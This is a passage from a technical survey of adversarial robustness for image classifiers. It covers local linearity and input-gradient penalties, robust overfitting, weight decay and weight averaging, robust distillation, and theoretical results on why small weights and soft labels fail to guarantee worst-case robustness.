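$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

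which is the largest error that the first-order estimate makes anywhere within the budget. For every allowed change, the loss can then move by at most

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

The bound has one term for the slope of the loss and one for the error of the linear estimate. Local linearity regularisation penalises both by adding $\lambda\gamma + \mu\,|\delta^{*\top} \nabla_x L(x)|$ to the ordinary loss, where $\gamma$ is the largest error and $\delta^*$ is the input change that produces it. Finding $\delta^*$ takes a few steps of PGD, as in attack-based training, but here PGD maximises the error of the estimate instead of the loss.

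The difference matters most when the search is short. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one or two search steps, then tested them at a perturbation size of 8/255 with a strong attack that tries every wrong class from many starting points.

| Search steps in training | Training on attacks | Penalty on $\gamma$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 44.50% |

A network can defeat a short attack by bending its loss surface, but this does not lower $\gamma$, which measures that bending. One step was still too few to find the bending.

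With ten search steps in training, the local linearity penalty did slightly better than its rivals, but its extra steps meant it saved little computation. Qin and colleagues retrained each method on the same CIFAR-10 architecture, replacing rectified linear units with a smooth version. Robust accuracy was 51.13% for local linearity, 49.48% for TRADES (the variant of attack-based training mentioned earlier), 48.79% for PGD training and 45.43% for CURE. The network that CURE's inventors had published scored 37.57% under this attack, several points below the figure they reported.

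On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, training with the penalty and two search steps gave 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, against 39.7% and 69.2% for PGD training with 30 steps. It took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. These figures come from 1,000 test images and exclude the stronger attack on every wrong class, which was too slow to run with 1,000 classes. At 16/255 the robustness advantage disappeared, with the penalised network scoring 6.1% under attack and PGD training 6.3%. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy from 64.1% to 51.2%.

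One-step training later used the same idea. *SORA* describes GradAlign (2020) as comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget and rewarding a small angle between them. GradAlign takes a finite step in a random direction, while the FGSM attack used alongside it searches for a harmful direction.

### The plain gradient penalty on smooth networks

Penalties on the gradient at the image alone had a poor record on large datasets until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, went back to the first-order formula. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network, on

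$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_1$$

with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and a constant $\sigma$ that accounts for the scaling of the pixels. The training used no altered images. They tested the result on ImageNet with AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
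| Three-step PGD training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The input-gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training at 4/255 and took 63% of the time per batch. The accuracy gap widens as the attack budget grows, as expected if the penalty captures only the first-order part of the loss. The comparison may understate the difference at small budgets, since the PGD network was trained at 4/255 throughout.

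The gradient penalty's success depended on smooth activation functions. In a controlled test, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with rectified linear units and to a copy with a smooth activation function. The original lost much of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, while the smooth copy ended up close to its PGD-trained counterpart. A plausible explanation is that a network with rectified linear units consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. The gradient at an image describes only the piece that contains it, so training can flatten that piece while the next one stays steep. A smooth network's slope changes gradually, so its gradient at the image is more closely tied to its behaviour nearby.

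This narrows the case for searching for attacks during training. In smooth networks, the search added about 4.5 points at a moderate budget of 4/255, while in non-smooth networks it accounted for most of the difference.

Researchers are still developing penalties that take less computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents a regulariser that takes no derivative with respect to the image. On MNIST it kept 99.27% accuracy under $L_2$ changes of relative size 0.01, against 99.20% for 40-step PGD training, and 98.97% against 99.02% at 0.02. These changes are very small. A typical MNIST digit has an $L_2$ length of about 9, so if the sizes are relative to the image, the larger change has a length of about 0.2. Carlini and Wagner needed changes with an average length of 1.76 to make an ordinary network predict a chosen wrong class.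 Under $L_\infty$ attacks, PGD training was more accurate at every budget tested, and it led by 35 percentage points at 0.15, half the usual MNIST budget.

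## Weight decay and distillation used inside attack-based training

Weight decay and distillation gave little protection to networks trained only on ordinary images, but both became useful once the training images were adversarial examples. Both methods reduce the particular kind of overfitting that training on attacks causes, in which a network is less robust on new images than on its training images.

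### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that networks trained on PGD attacks become less robust on test images if they train for too long, whereas longer training usually doesn't make an ordinary network worse on test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% just after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, a decline they called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, and clean accuracy on test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

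Robust accuracy fell in the same way on other datasets, from 61.0% to 54.4% on house numbers, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is milder at a budget of 2/255 than at the usual 8/255.

Robust overfitting is harder to notice than catastrophic overfitting because it appears only on images that the network has not trained on, whereas a stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting.

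The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer holds back 1,000 training images, attacks them throughout training, and keeps the weights that did best on them. Early stopping alone matched much of the progress since 2017. With the same architecture and 20-step attack, PGD training stopped early reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with 56.6% reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also relied on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let the training finish.

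### Weight penalties against early stopping

Rice and colleagues then used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 to test whether standard regularisation could replace early stopping. In the table, the final figure is the average over the last five training passes, and the best figure is the highest at any point.

| Method | Final robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
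| $L_1$ penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| $L_2$ penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Extra images, labelled by another network | 52.9% | 59.8% |

By the end of training, neither penalty did nearly as well as early stopping. Light penalties did not remove the overfitting, and heavy ones removed it only by restricting the network so much that it did equally badly on training and test images. Adding an $L_2$ penalty to early stopping gained 0.3 points, while adding extra images gained more than six.

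The final error with the $L_2$ penalty is uncertain because the paper gives it as 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in an appendix. The 8.8-point gap printed beside the lower figure fits only the higher one. The paper also gives the best coefficient as both 0.05 and 0.005. The penalty did worse than early stopping on either error figure.

This experiment used only $L_2$ coefficients of 0.0005 or more, most of them spaced a factor of ten apart. The results therefore show that heavier decay did not help, but not whether lighter decay would have.

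### Between 0.0001 and 0.0005

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined lighter weight decay in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They found that 21 published versions of attack-based training all used an $L_2$ decay of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. To compare these values, they trained networks that differed only in weight decay on PGD attacks against CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used batches of 128 images and 110 passes through the data, and cut the learning rate after passes 100 and 105. They kept the most robust set of weights for each network, so early stopping was already in use.

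| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, network twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 53.26% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 7.2 points of accuracy under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Doubling the network's width added only about one point at the best setting. Clean accuracy was nearly the same at both decay values, so a developer who tuned weight decay on it would have had no reason to prefer 0.0005.

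The weight decay setting of 0.0002 probably spread from the work of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES used it too. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with 0.0005, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the other settings. That put it above every network trained without extra images that was then on the AutoAttack ranking. Differences this large could hide the gains that papers claimed for new training methods, or be mistaken for them.

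Networks with lighter weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Cutting the learning rate before the overfitting began did not make them as robust as networks with heavier decay. Slices through the decision boundary showed wider margins around the images with a weight decay of 0.0005.

The best range for this setting is narrow, however. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained another kind of network on CIFAR-10 at five closely spaced values and tested it only with 20-step PGD.

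| Weight decay | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 48.28% | 49.69% | 54.14% | 52.67% | 49.69% |

The best weight decay also depends on the architecture. With several less common activation functions, Pang and colleagues had to reduce it to 0.00005, because 0.0005 made the networks much worse.

Weight decay cannot make up for a weak training attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports that an $L_2$ penalty failed to prevent the collapse of robustness in one-step adversarial training. After the collapse, the network has no robustness that could generalize to new images.

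### Averaging the weights

Another way to regularise the weights is to average them over the course of training. After each update, the training program adjusts a second copy $\theta'$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.995$, the copy $\theta'$ is roughly an average of $\theta$ over the last 200 updates. Training continues on $\theta$, and the developer uses $\theta'$ as the finished network.

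*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) measured the effect of weight averaging on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack and a further strong attack. Averaging added 1.41 percentage points of robust accuracy without extra images and 0.73 points with them. The averaged network's robust accuracy also stayed near its peak for about 25 passes over the training data, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The WideResNet-70-16 that reached 57.14% robust accuracy in 2020 used weight averaging, along with TRADES and a smoother activation function.

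Weight averaging delays robust overfitting but does not remove it. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged weights also deteriorate after the learning rate drops, because they track the weights being trained. Averaging still helped when extra images had removed the overfitting, so delaying overfitting is not its only benefit.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) attacks the weights as well as the inputs during training. It looks for the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on adversarial examples, then trains the network to have a low loss even after that change. The limit on the change is proportional to the size of each layer's weights, so scaling up the weights doesn't make the change relatively smaller.

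For one-step training, weight averaging has been more useful than a weight penalty. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compared the weights just before and just after robustness collapsed. Moving from the first set to the second barely changed the training loss but destroyed most of the robustness, so minimizing the loss did not reverse the change. The averaged weights did not accumulate this drift and stayed robust. Combined with a modified one-step method, averaging prevented the collapse in every run and gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method on three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it also beat multi-step training with about half the computation.

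### Distilling from a robust teacher

Distillation returned to robustness research in its original role, as a way to make networks smaller. Small networks gain less from training on attacks, and phones cannot run the large ones. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained a small student to copy a large robust teacher while under attack. Their loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

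$$\alpha t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\, T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(S^t(x), y\big)$$

Here $S^t$ and $T^t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature $t$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The change $\delta$ comes from ten steps of PGD against the student. The factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between copying the teacher and classifying unaltered images correctly. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the second term.

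| | Defensive distillation | Adversarially robust distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training | Unaltered images, high temperature | Attacked images, usual temperature |
| Student's size | Same as the teacher | Usually much smaller |
| Student's training images | Unaltered | Attacked afresh at every update |
| Target | Teacher's soft labels for the unaltered image | Teacher's soft labels for the unaltered image |
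| Temperature in distillation | Up to 100 | 30 on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 |
| Temperature in use | 1 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature after training does less harm in the newer method. Its teacher is trained at the usual temperature and has logits of ordinary size, so a student can match them at any temperature without developing the enlarged logits that masked the gradient in defensive distillation. Temperature also has little effect on robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust teacher using only unaltered images, the student's robust accuracy was 35.44% at a temperature of 1 and between 38% and 39% at every setting tested from 10 to 100.

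Their experiments on CIFAR-10 separate the teacher's contribution from that of the attacks. The student in each row is MobileNetV2, a mobile-device network with about 2.3 million weights, and the attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Teacher | Student's training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Attack-trained ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 76.86% | 38.21% |
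| None | Attacked | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Attacked | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Attack-trained ResNet-18 | Attacked | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher gave the student no robustness. Labels from a teacher with 44.46% robust accuracy passed on much of that robustness without any attacks on the student, but the method was unreliable. A larger attack-trained teacher with 45.75% robust accuracy produced a student with only 5.46%, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.36% produced one with 1.30%. Training the student on attacks gave most of the robustness even without a teacher. Adding a robust teacher raised robust accuracy by about three points, and by nearly five on CIFAR-100.

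### The gains under AutoAttack

Goldblum and colleagues tested their method against several gradient attacks, including PGD with 1,000 steps, but AutoAttack did not yet exist. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained the method and its successors with the same robust teacher and tested them all with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

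The successors mainly change the teacher's role. RSLAD also uses the teacher's soft labels to generate the attacks. AdaAD searches for the altered image on which teacher and student disagree most. CGARD, proposed by Li and colleagues, searches for two altered images at once, one that is hard for the student and one on which the teacher is at least as sure of the correct class as on the original.

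| Training method | ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 51.53% | 48.04% | 45.11% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 53.72% | 50.01% | 47.12% |
| Adversarially robust distillation | 53.65% | 50.01% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 55.61% | 51.49% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 56.17% | 52.02% | 49.95% |
| CGARD | 56.47% | 52.46% | 50.86% |

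The gains hold under AutoAttack, which lowers the distilled networks' accuracy about as much as that of the PGD-trained ones. This gives no sign of the gradient masking that undermined defensive distillation. The best method added 4.4 points to ResNet-18 and 5.8 to MobileNetV2.

PGD training is a weak baseline, though. Squeeze training, a newer form of attack-based training that Li and colleagues also used for the teacher, matched the original distillation method on ResNet-18 without a teacher. The best distillation method gained about 2.5 points over squeeze training. Newer refinements add even less. *CARD* (2026) reports gains of 0.17 and 0.20 points on ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, or about 20 more test images classified correctly out of 10,000.

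### A network as its own teacher

Goldblum and colleagues also distilled a robust ResNet-18 into a new ResNet-18, and robust accuracy under PGD rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. Compression can't explain the gain, because the two networks were the same size. Much of it probably came from correcting overfitting in the original network, which had trained for 200 passes over the data with a weight decay of 0.0002, on the schedule that produced robust overfitting. Li and colleagues got 51.53% on the same architecture with PGD training alone.

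This makes self-distillation a possible remedy for robust overfitting. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used self-distillation to smooth the logits and weight averaging to smooth the weights. They also ran transfer attacks to rule out gradient masking. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that self-distillation can be enough without averaging if its settings are right, and that the benefit of averaging depends on when it starts and how quickly it discounts old weights.

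Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trace the problem to ordinary labels, which train a network to be completely certain about an image that an attacker has just altered. Robust networks tend to give less extreme probabilities that match their accuracy better. Plain label smoothing helps a little, adding at most 0.8 points under AutoAttack in tests by Pang and colleagues.

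### Strong teachers and weak students

A more robust teacher can make the student less robust. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to distil published CIFAR-10 networks into a ResNet-18. The first two columns of figures are AutoAttack accuracies, and the last is the drop in the student's PGD accuracy from its peak to the end of training.

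| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (2021) | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2021) | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |

The network at the top of RobustBench was one of the two worst teachers. Both were extremely confident, even on images that fooled the student, so their soft labels were nearly the same as ordinary labels. When Lee and Chung mixed the true labels into a good teacher's output, the student became less stable as the share of true labels rose.

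Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, even at their most robust. Out of 50,000 images, they found 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can make confident predictions on many images that a small student cannot learn robustly. The student can match that confidence only by memorising incidental noise, which an attacker can then exploit on new images.

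They prove this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of the useful features. If the teacher is unsure about images with that feature, the student's robust error on the other images goes to zero, but if the teacher is confident, the error stays at about one half or more. Real students are not completely unable to represent a feature in this way, so the proof shows only a possible mechanism, and the CIFAR-10 experiments are needed to show that it matters.

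In those experiments, Lee and Chung measured the teachers' uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 2.30 for ten equally likely classes. On the unlearnable images, one teacher averaged 0.059 and another 1.882. Across five distillation methods, the confident teacher's students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.59%. This gap was wider than the gap between any two methods with the same teacher. Likewise, in self-distillation, using a copy of the network saved at its most robust point as the teacher reduced overfitting, while using a copy saved at the end of training made it worse.

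## Why small weights and soft labels do not control the worst case

Weight decay constrains a network's weights, and distillation constrains its outputs at the training images. But robustness depends on the outputs at every point within the perturbation budget around each image. For one family of linear classifiers, a penalty on the weights controls the worst case exactly, but deep networks on ordinary image data do not meet the conditions for this result.

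### Where a weight penalty equals robustness

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, $\max(1 - ys,\, 0)$, where $s = w^\top x + b$ is the score. This loss is zero for an image with a margin $ys$ of at least 1, and it rises in a straight line as the margin falls below that. Xu and colleagues let an adversary shift each of the $m$ training images by some $\delta_i$, with a limit $c$ on the total length of all the shifts. They proved that for every $w$ and $b$

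$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^* \le c}\; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(1 - y_i(w^\top (x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\big) = c\,\lVert w \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b),\, 0\big)$$

The left side is the total loss under the worst shifts, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a weight penalty. The star marks the dual norm, so an $L_2$ penalty corresponds to shifts measured in $L_2$, and an $L_1$ penalty to shifts measured in $L_\infty$.

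The equality requires training images that no linear classifier can separate. Any boundary then leaves at least one image on the wrong side, where the hinge loss rises as the margin falls. The adversary can use the whole budget on that image and raise the total loss by exactly $c\lVert w \rVert$. No other choice raises the loss more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. For example, if the weight vector has length 2 and $c = 0.5$, the loss rises by 1. Using the same budget on an image with a margin of 3 would lower its margin to 2 and add no loss. If a linear classifier can separate the images, the right side of the equality is only an upper bound.

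The images also have to share one budget, whereas an attacker on a deployed classifier can change every image by the full $\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues note that giving each image its own budget, large enough to cover every case in their theorem, would allow a total of $mc$. The matching penalty could then be $m$ times larger, which they call overly conservative. They report that classifiers with a norm penalty often do better than those built for separate budgets when the disturbance resembles noise and is not adversarial. Tanay and Griffin cited the theorem in 2018 to support their idea that a boundary tilts by overfitting noisy images.

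The result extends to support vector machines with curved boundaries, which map each image to a set of features and then apply a linear classifier to them. Here the theorem covers changes to the features, and it also covers changes to the pixels if the map does not enlarge small changes too much. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$, a common choice, a pixel change of length $r$ moves the features by at most $\sqrt{2\gamma}\,r$. This limit is known before training because the designer chooses the map, whereas a deep network learns its map.

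### A bound that multiplies with depth

Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet network from 2012, could magnify a change in its input. The limit for a layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, since rectified linear units and max-pooling never magnify a change. The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the other three. Their product is about 793,000, leaving out the normalisation layers, which can add factors of their own.

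Suppose the correct class leads by 10 logits. A change of length $r$ can shift the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 793{,}000 \times r$, so the bound guarantees that the answer stays the same only for changes shorter than about 0.000009. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet had an $L_2$ length of about 2.5, if the images had 224 by 224 pixels. The length of the smallest harmful change lies somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 280,000.

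The product of the layers' norms can be far above the network's true maximum magnification, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Eight layers of norm 2 give a bound of 256. If all eight double changes in the same direction, the network magnifies those changes 256 times. But if the odd layers double changes in the first of two directions and halve them in the second, and the even layers do the reverse, the network leaves every change at its original length. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. A large bound explains why weight decay gives no useful guarantee, but not why attacks succeed.

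Weight decay could make the bound useful only by shrinking it much faster than the network's lead between classes. Dividing every weight in AlexNet by 5.5 would reduce the product to about 1, but it would also divide the logits by about 793,000, apart from the effect of offsets and normalisation. The lead would fall from 10 to about 0.00001, and the guaranteed distance would stay the same, as in the linear example with halved weights. To increase that distance, the network would have to learn a large lead again while its weights stayed small.

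In a deep network, weight decay can shrink the weights to zero, so that the network gives the same output for every image. Consider a chain of eight layers that each multiply their input by the same weight $s$, so that an input of 1 gives an output of $s^8$. Raising one weight raises the output at the rate $s^7$. The logistic loss never changes faster than the output, so the data push each weight upwards with a gradient of at most $s^7$. Weight decay pushes it down with a gradient of $\lambda s$, which is larger whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $s^6$. That threshold is 1 at $s = 1$ but only about 0.016 at $s = 0.5$, so as the weights shrink, a much smaller coefficient is enough to keep shrinking them.

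A real network has many paths and is less brittle than this chain, but the example is consistent with the failures described earlier, in which heavy weight decay stopped deep networks from learning.

### What a soft label leaves open

A soft label constrains the student's output at one image but not at the images around it. Suppose that two images lie at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and that a teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first class. The student matches these with scores of 2.2 and −2.2. If its score falls linearly between the two images, the decision boundary is at 0.5. If the score instead drops to −2.2 by position 0.02 and then stays flat, the student matches both labels equally well, but a change of just over 0.01 flips its prediction for the first image.

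Both students have the same distillation loss, but training on attacks with a budget of 0.3 would favour the first, because only the second has a high loss on those attacks. The example shows that soft labels permit a fragile solution, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence, since a student trained on an ordinary teacher's soft labels had no robustness.

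### Fragile features that generalise

Some patterns that an attacker can exploit hold in new images as well as in the training images, so reducing overfitting does not necessarily protect a model against attacks.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with one robust feature and many fragile ones, a type of example that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues introduced in 2018. In a version with numbers, one input equals the label, +1 or −1, in 90% of images and has the opposite sign in the rest. Another 10,000 inputs are almost pure noise, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right in 99.9% of images. An attacker who can change every input by 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03 to −0.03.

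| | Classifier using the 10,000 weak inputs | Classifier using the one strong input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.9% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack, budget 0.06 | 0.1% | 90% |
| $L_2$ norm of the weights | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| $L_1$ norm of the weights | 33 | 1.25 |

The last two rows scale both classifiers to give the correct class an average score of 1. An $L_2$ penalty therefore favours the fragile classifier, whose weight vector is about a quarter as long, because spreading a score over many small weights keeps the $L_2$ norm small. An $L_1$ penalty favours the robust classifier, but only because the weak features here are single inputs, unlike the features inside a deep network. Distillation does not help, because an accurate teacher has learned to use the weak inputs and its soft labels reflect them.

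Andrew Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real images in 2019. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the data they built. In one experiment they used PGD to change each training image slightly so that a network returned another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. The target class was random in one version, while in the other it depended on the original class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label. Networks trained on these sets in the ordinary way still learned to classify normal images, so the small changes must have contained information about the classes that also holds in unaltered images.

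They also made a training set that kept only the features an attack-trained network uses. For each original image, they started from a different image and adjusted its pixels until the network's internal representation of it matched that of the original. Ordinary training on this set gave some robustness, but ordinary training on a matching set built from an undefended network did not. The choice of features therefore affected robustness even when the training method stayed the same. Building the robust set still requires an attack-trained network, so this method does not avoid attack-based training.

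Critics replied that some adversarial examples may not use such features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and argues that the 2019 theory does not explain them. The relabelling experiment would work even if only some of the changes carried class information, so it shows that fragile features exist and contribute, but not that they explain every adversarial example. Smoothing a network might remove bugs, but using it to remove useful fragile features would somewhat reduce clean accuracy.

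How much clean accuracy a robust classifier must lose is also an open question. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, every robust classifier must lose some. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) uses a model of images in which a network can be nearly perfect on both clean and attacked images. The small remaining loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that this second model may describe that dataset better, though robust accuracy there is still far from perfect.

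### Why ordinary training can choose the fragile network

If robust and fragile networks both classify the training images correctly, the training method determines which kind results. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, compare two such networks on a simple dataset. With 784 inputs, the dataset has 784 images, each with a different input set to 28 and the others to zero. Half the images belong to each class. Both networks have one hidden unit per image, and the sign of its output weight matches that image's class. In the first network, every unit has an offset of −1, so that only one unit responds to each image. The second network has incoming weights half as large and no offsets.

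| | With offsets | Without offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the training images | +1 or −1, all correct | +1 or −1, all correct |
| Sum of squared weights and offsets | 1,572 | 785 |
| $L_2$ change that flips an answer | At least 14 | 2.83 is enough |

In the second network, every unit is just below its activation threshold for every image. An attacker can raise each of the 392 inputs tied to the other class by 0.14. Each change moves the output only 0.005 toward the wrong class, but together they move it by 2, from +1 to −1. Weight decay penalises this network less than the first, since the sum of its squared weights is half as large. Scaling one layer up and the other down to compensate leaves every output unchanged, lowers this network's sum to 56 and hardly changes the first network's.

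Ordinary training has a similar preference with no penalty at all. Once a two-layer network with rectified linear units classifies all its training images correctly, continued training on the logistic loss makes the weights grow. An earlier theorem about training in very small steps says that their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every image}$$

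where $\Phi$ is the network's output. Training therefore favours small weights for a given margin in the output. For a linear classifier, this also gives the largest distance to the nearest image, but for a two-layer network it need not.

Vardi and colleagues proved that for $m$ nearly uncorrelated images, each a vector of $d$ inputs with length $\sqrt{d}$, a change with a length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the network's answer at every such stationary point, although a robust network exists that needs a change of order $\sqrt{d}$. The same change, added or subtracted according to the class, flips the answer for every training image on every network that this training could reach. This suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which a loose bound on the layers doesn't explain.

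The proof covers only training images and requires fewer images than inputs. In experiments on random data with 100 to 1,000 inputs, a single small change still worked when there were many more images than inputs. It flipped the predictions for at least 92% of the training set, the images with the smallest margins. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new images and much larger training sets. Their data form $k$ well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. A network with one hidden unit per cluster can classify the data so that only a change longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips an answer. But ordinary training reaches networks that a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can flip, because they respond to the directions of all the clusters at once. These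 networks still classify new images accurately, but the bias that prevents harmful overfitting also makes them fragile, whatever their width. Frei and colleagues also cite proofs by Sébastien Bubeck and others that, under certain assumptions, small networks cannot fit their training data without strongly magnifying some changes. Extra weights may therefore be necessary for robustness, but they are not sufficient.

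More detailed labels do not guarantee robustness either. *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images grouped into either two classes or ten. With two classes, the hidden weights mixed the features of several kinds of object, and with ten they kept the features more separate. But the paper proves that a network with many classes can have perfect clean accuracy and still be fragile. This matters for distillation, which also relies on giving the network more information about each image.

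These theorems cover two-layer networks on idealised data, and results differ in other settings. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) describes a proof by Hancheng Min and René Vidal that changing the activation function makes ordinary training find robust networks on clustered data. The paper's own example has two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Training approaches the most robust boundary, at 0, but the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. If the boundary is 0.1 away after 10,000 steps, halving that distance takes about 100 million steps. Small weights and robustness favour the same boundary in this problem, but ordinary training approaches it too slowly to benefit much.

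### How training on attacks changes the choice

Li and Li track step by step how a two-layer convolutional network learns robust and fragile features. In their simulation, each image has 16 patches. One contains a robust feature of strength 2, and the other 15 contain a fragile feature of strength 1. Early in training, the network learns each feature at a rate that depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across the patches, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the fragile one. The network therefore learns the fragile feature faster, and the loss falls close to zero before the network has learned much of the robust one.

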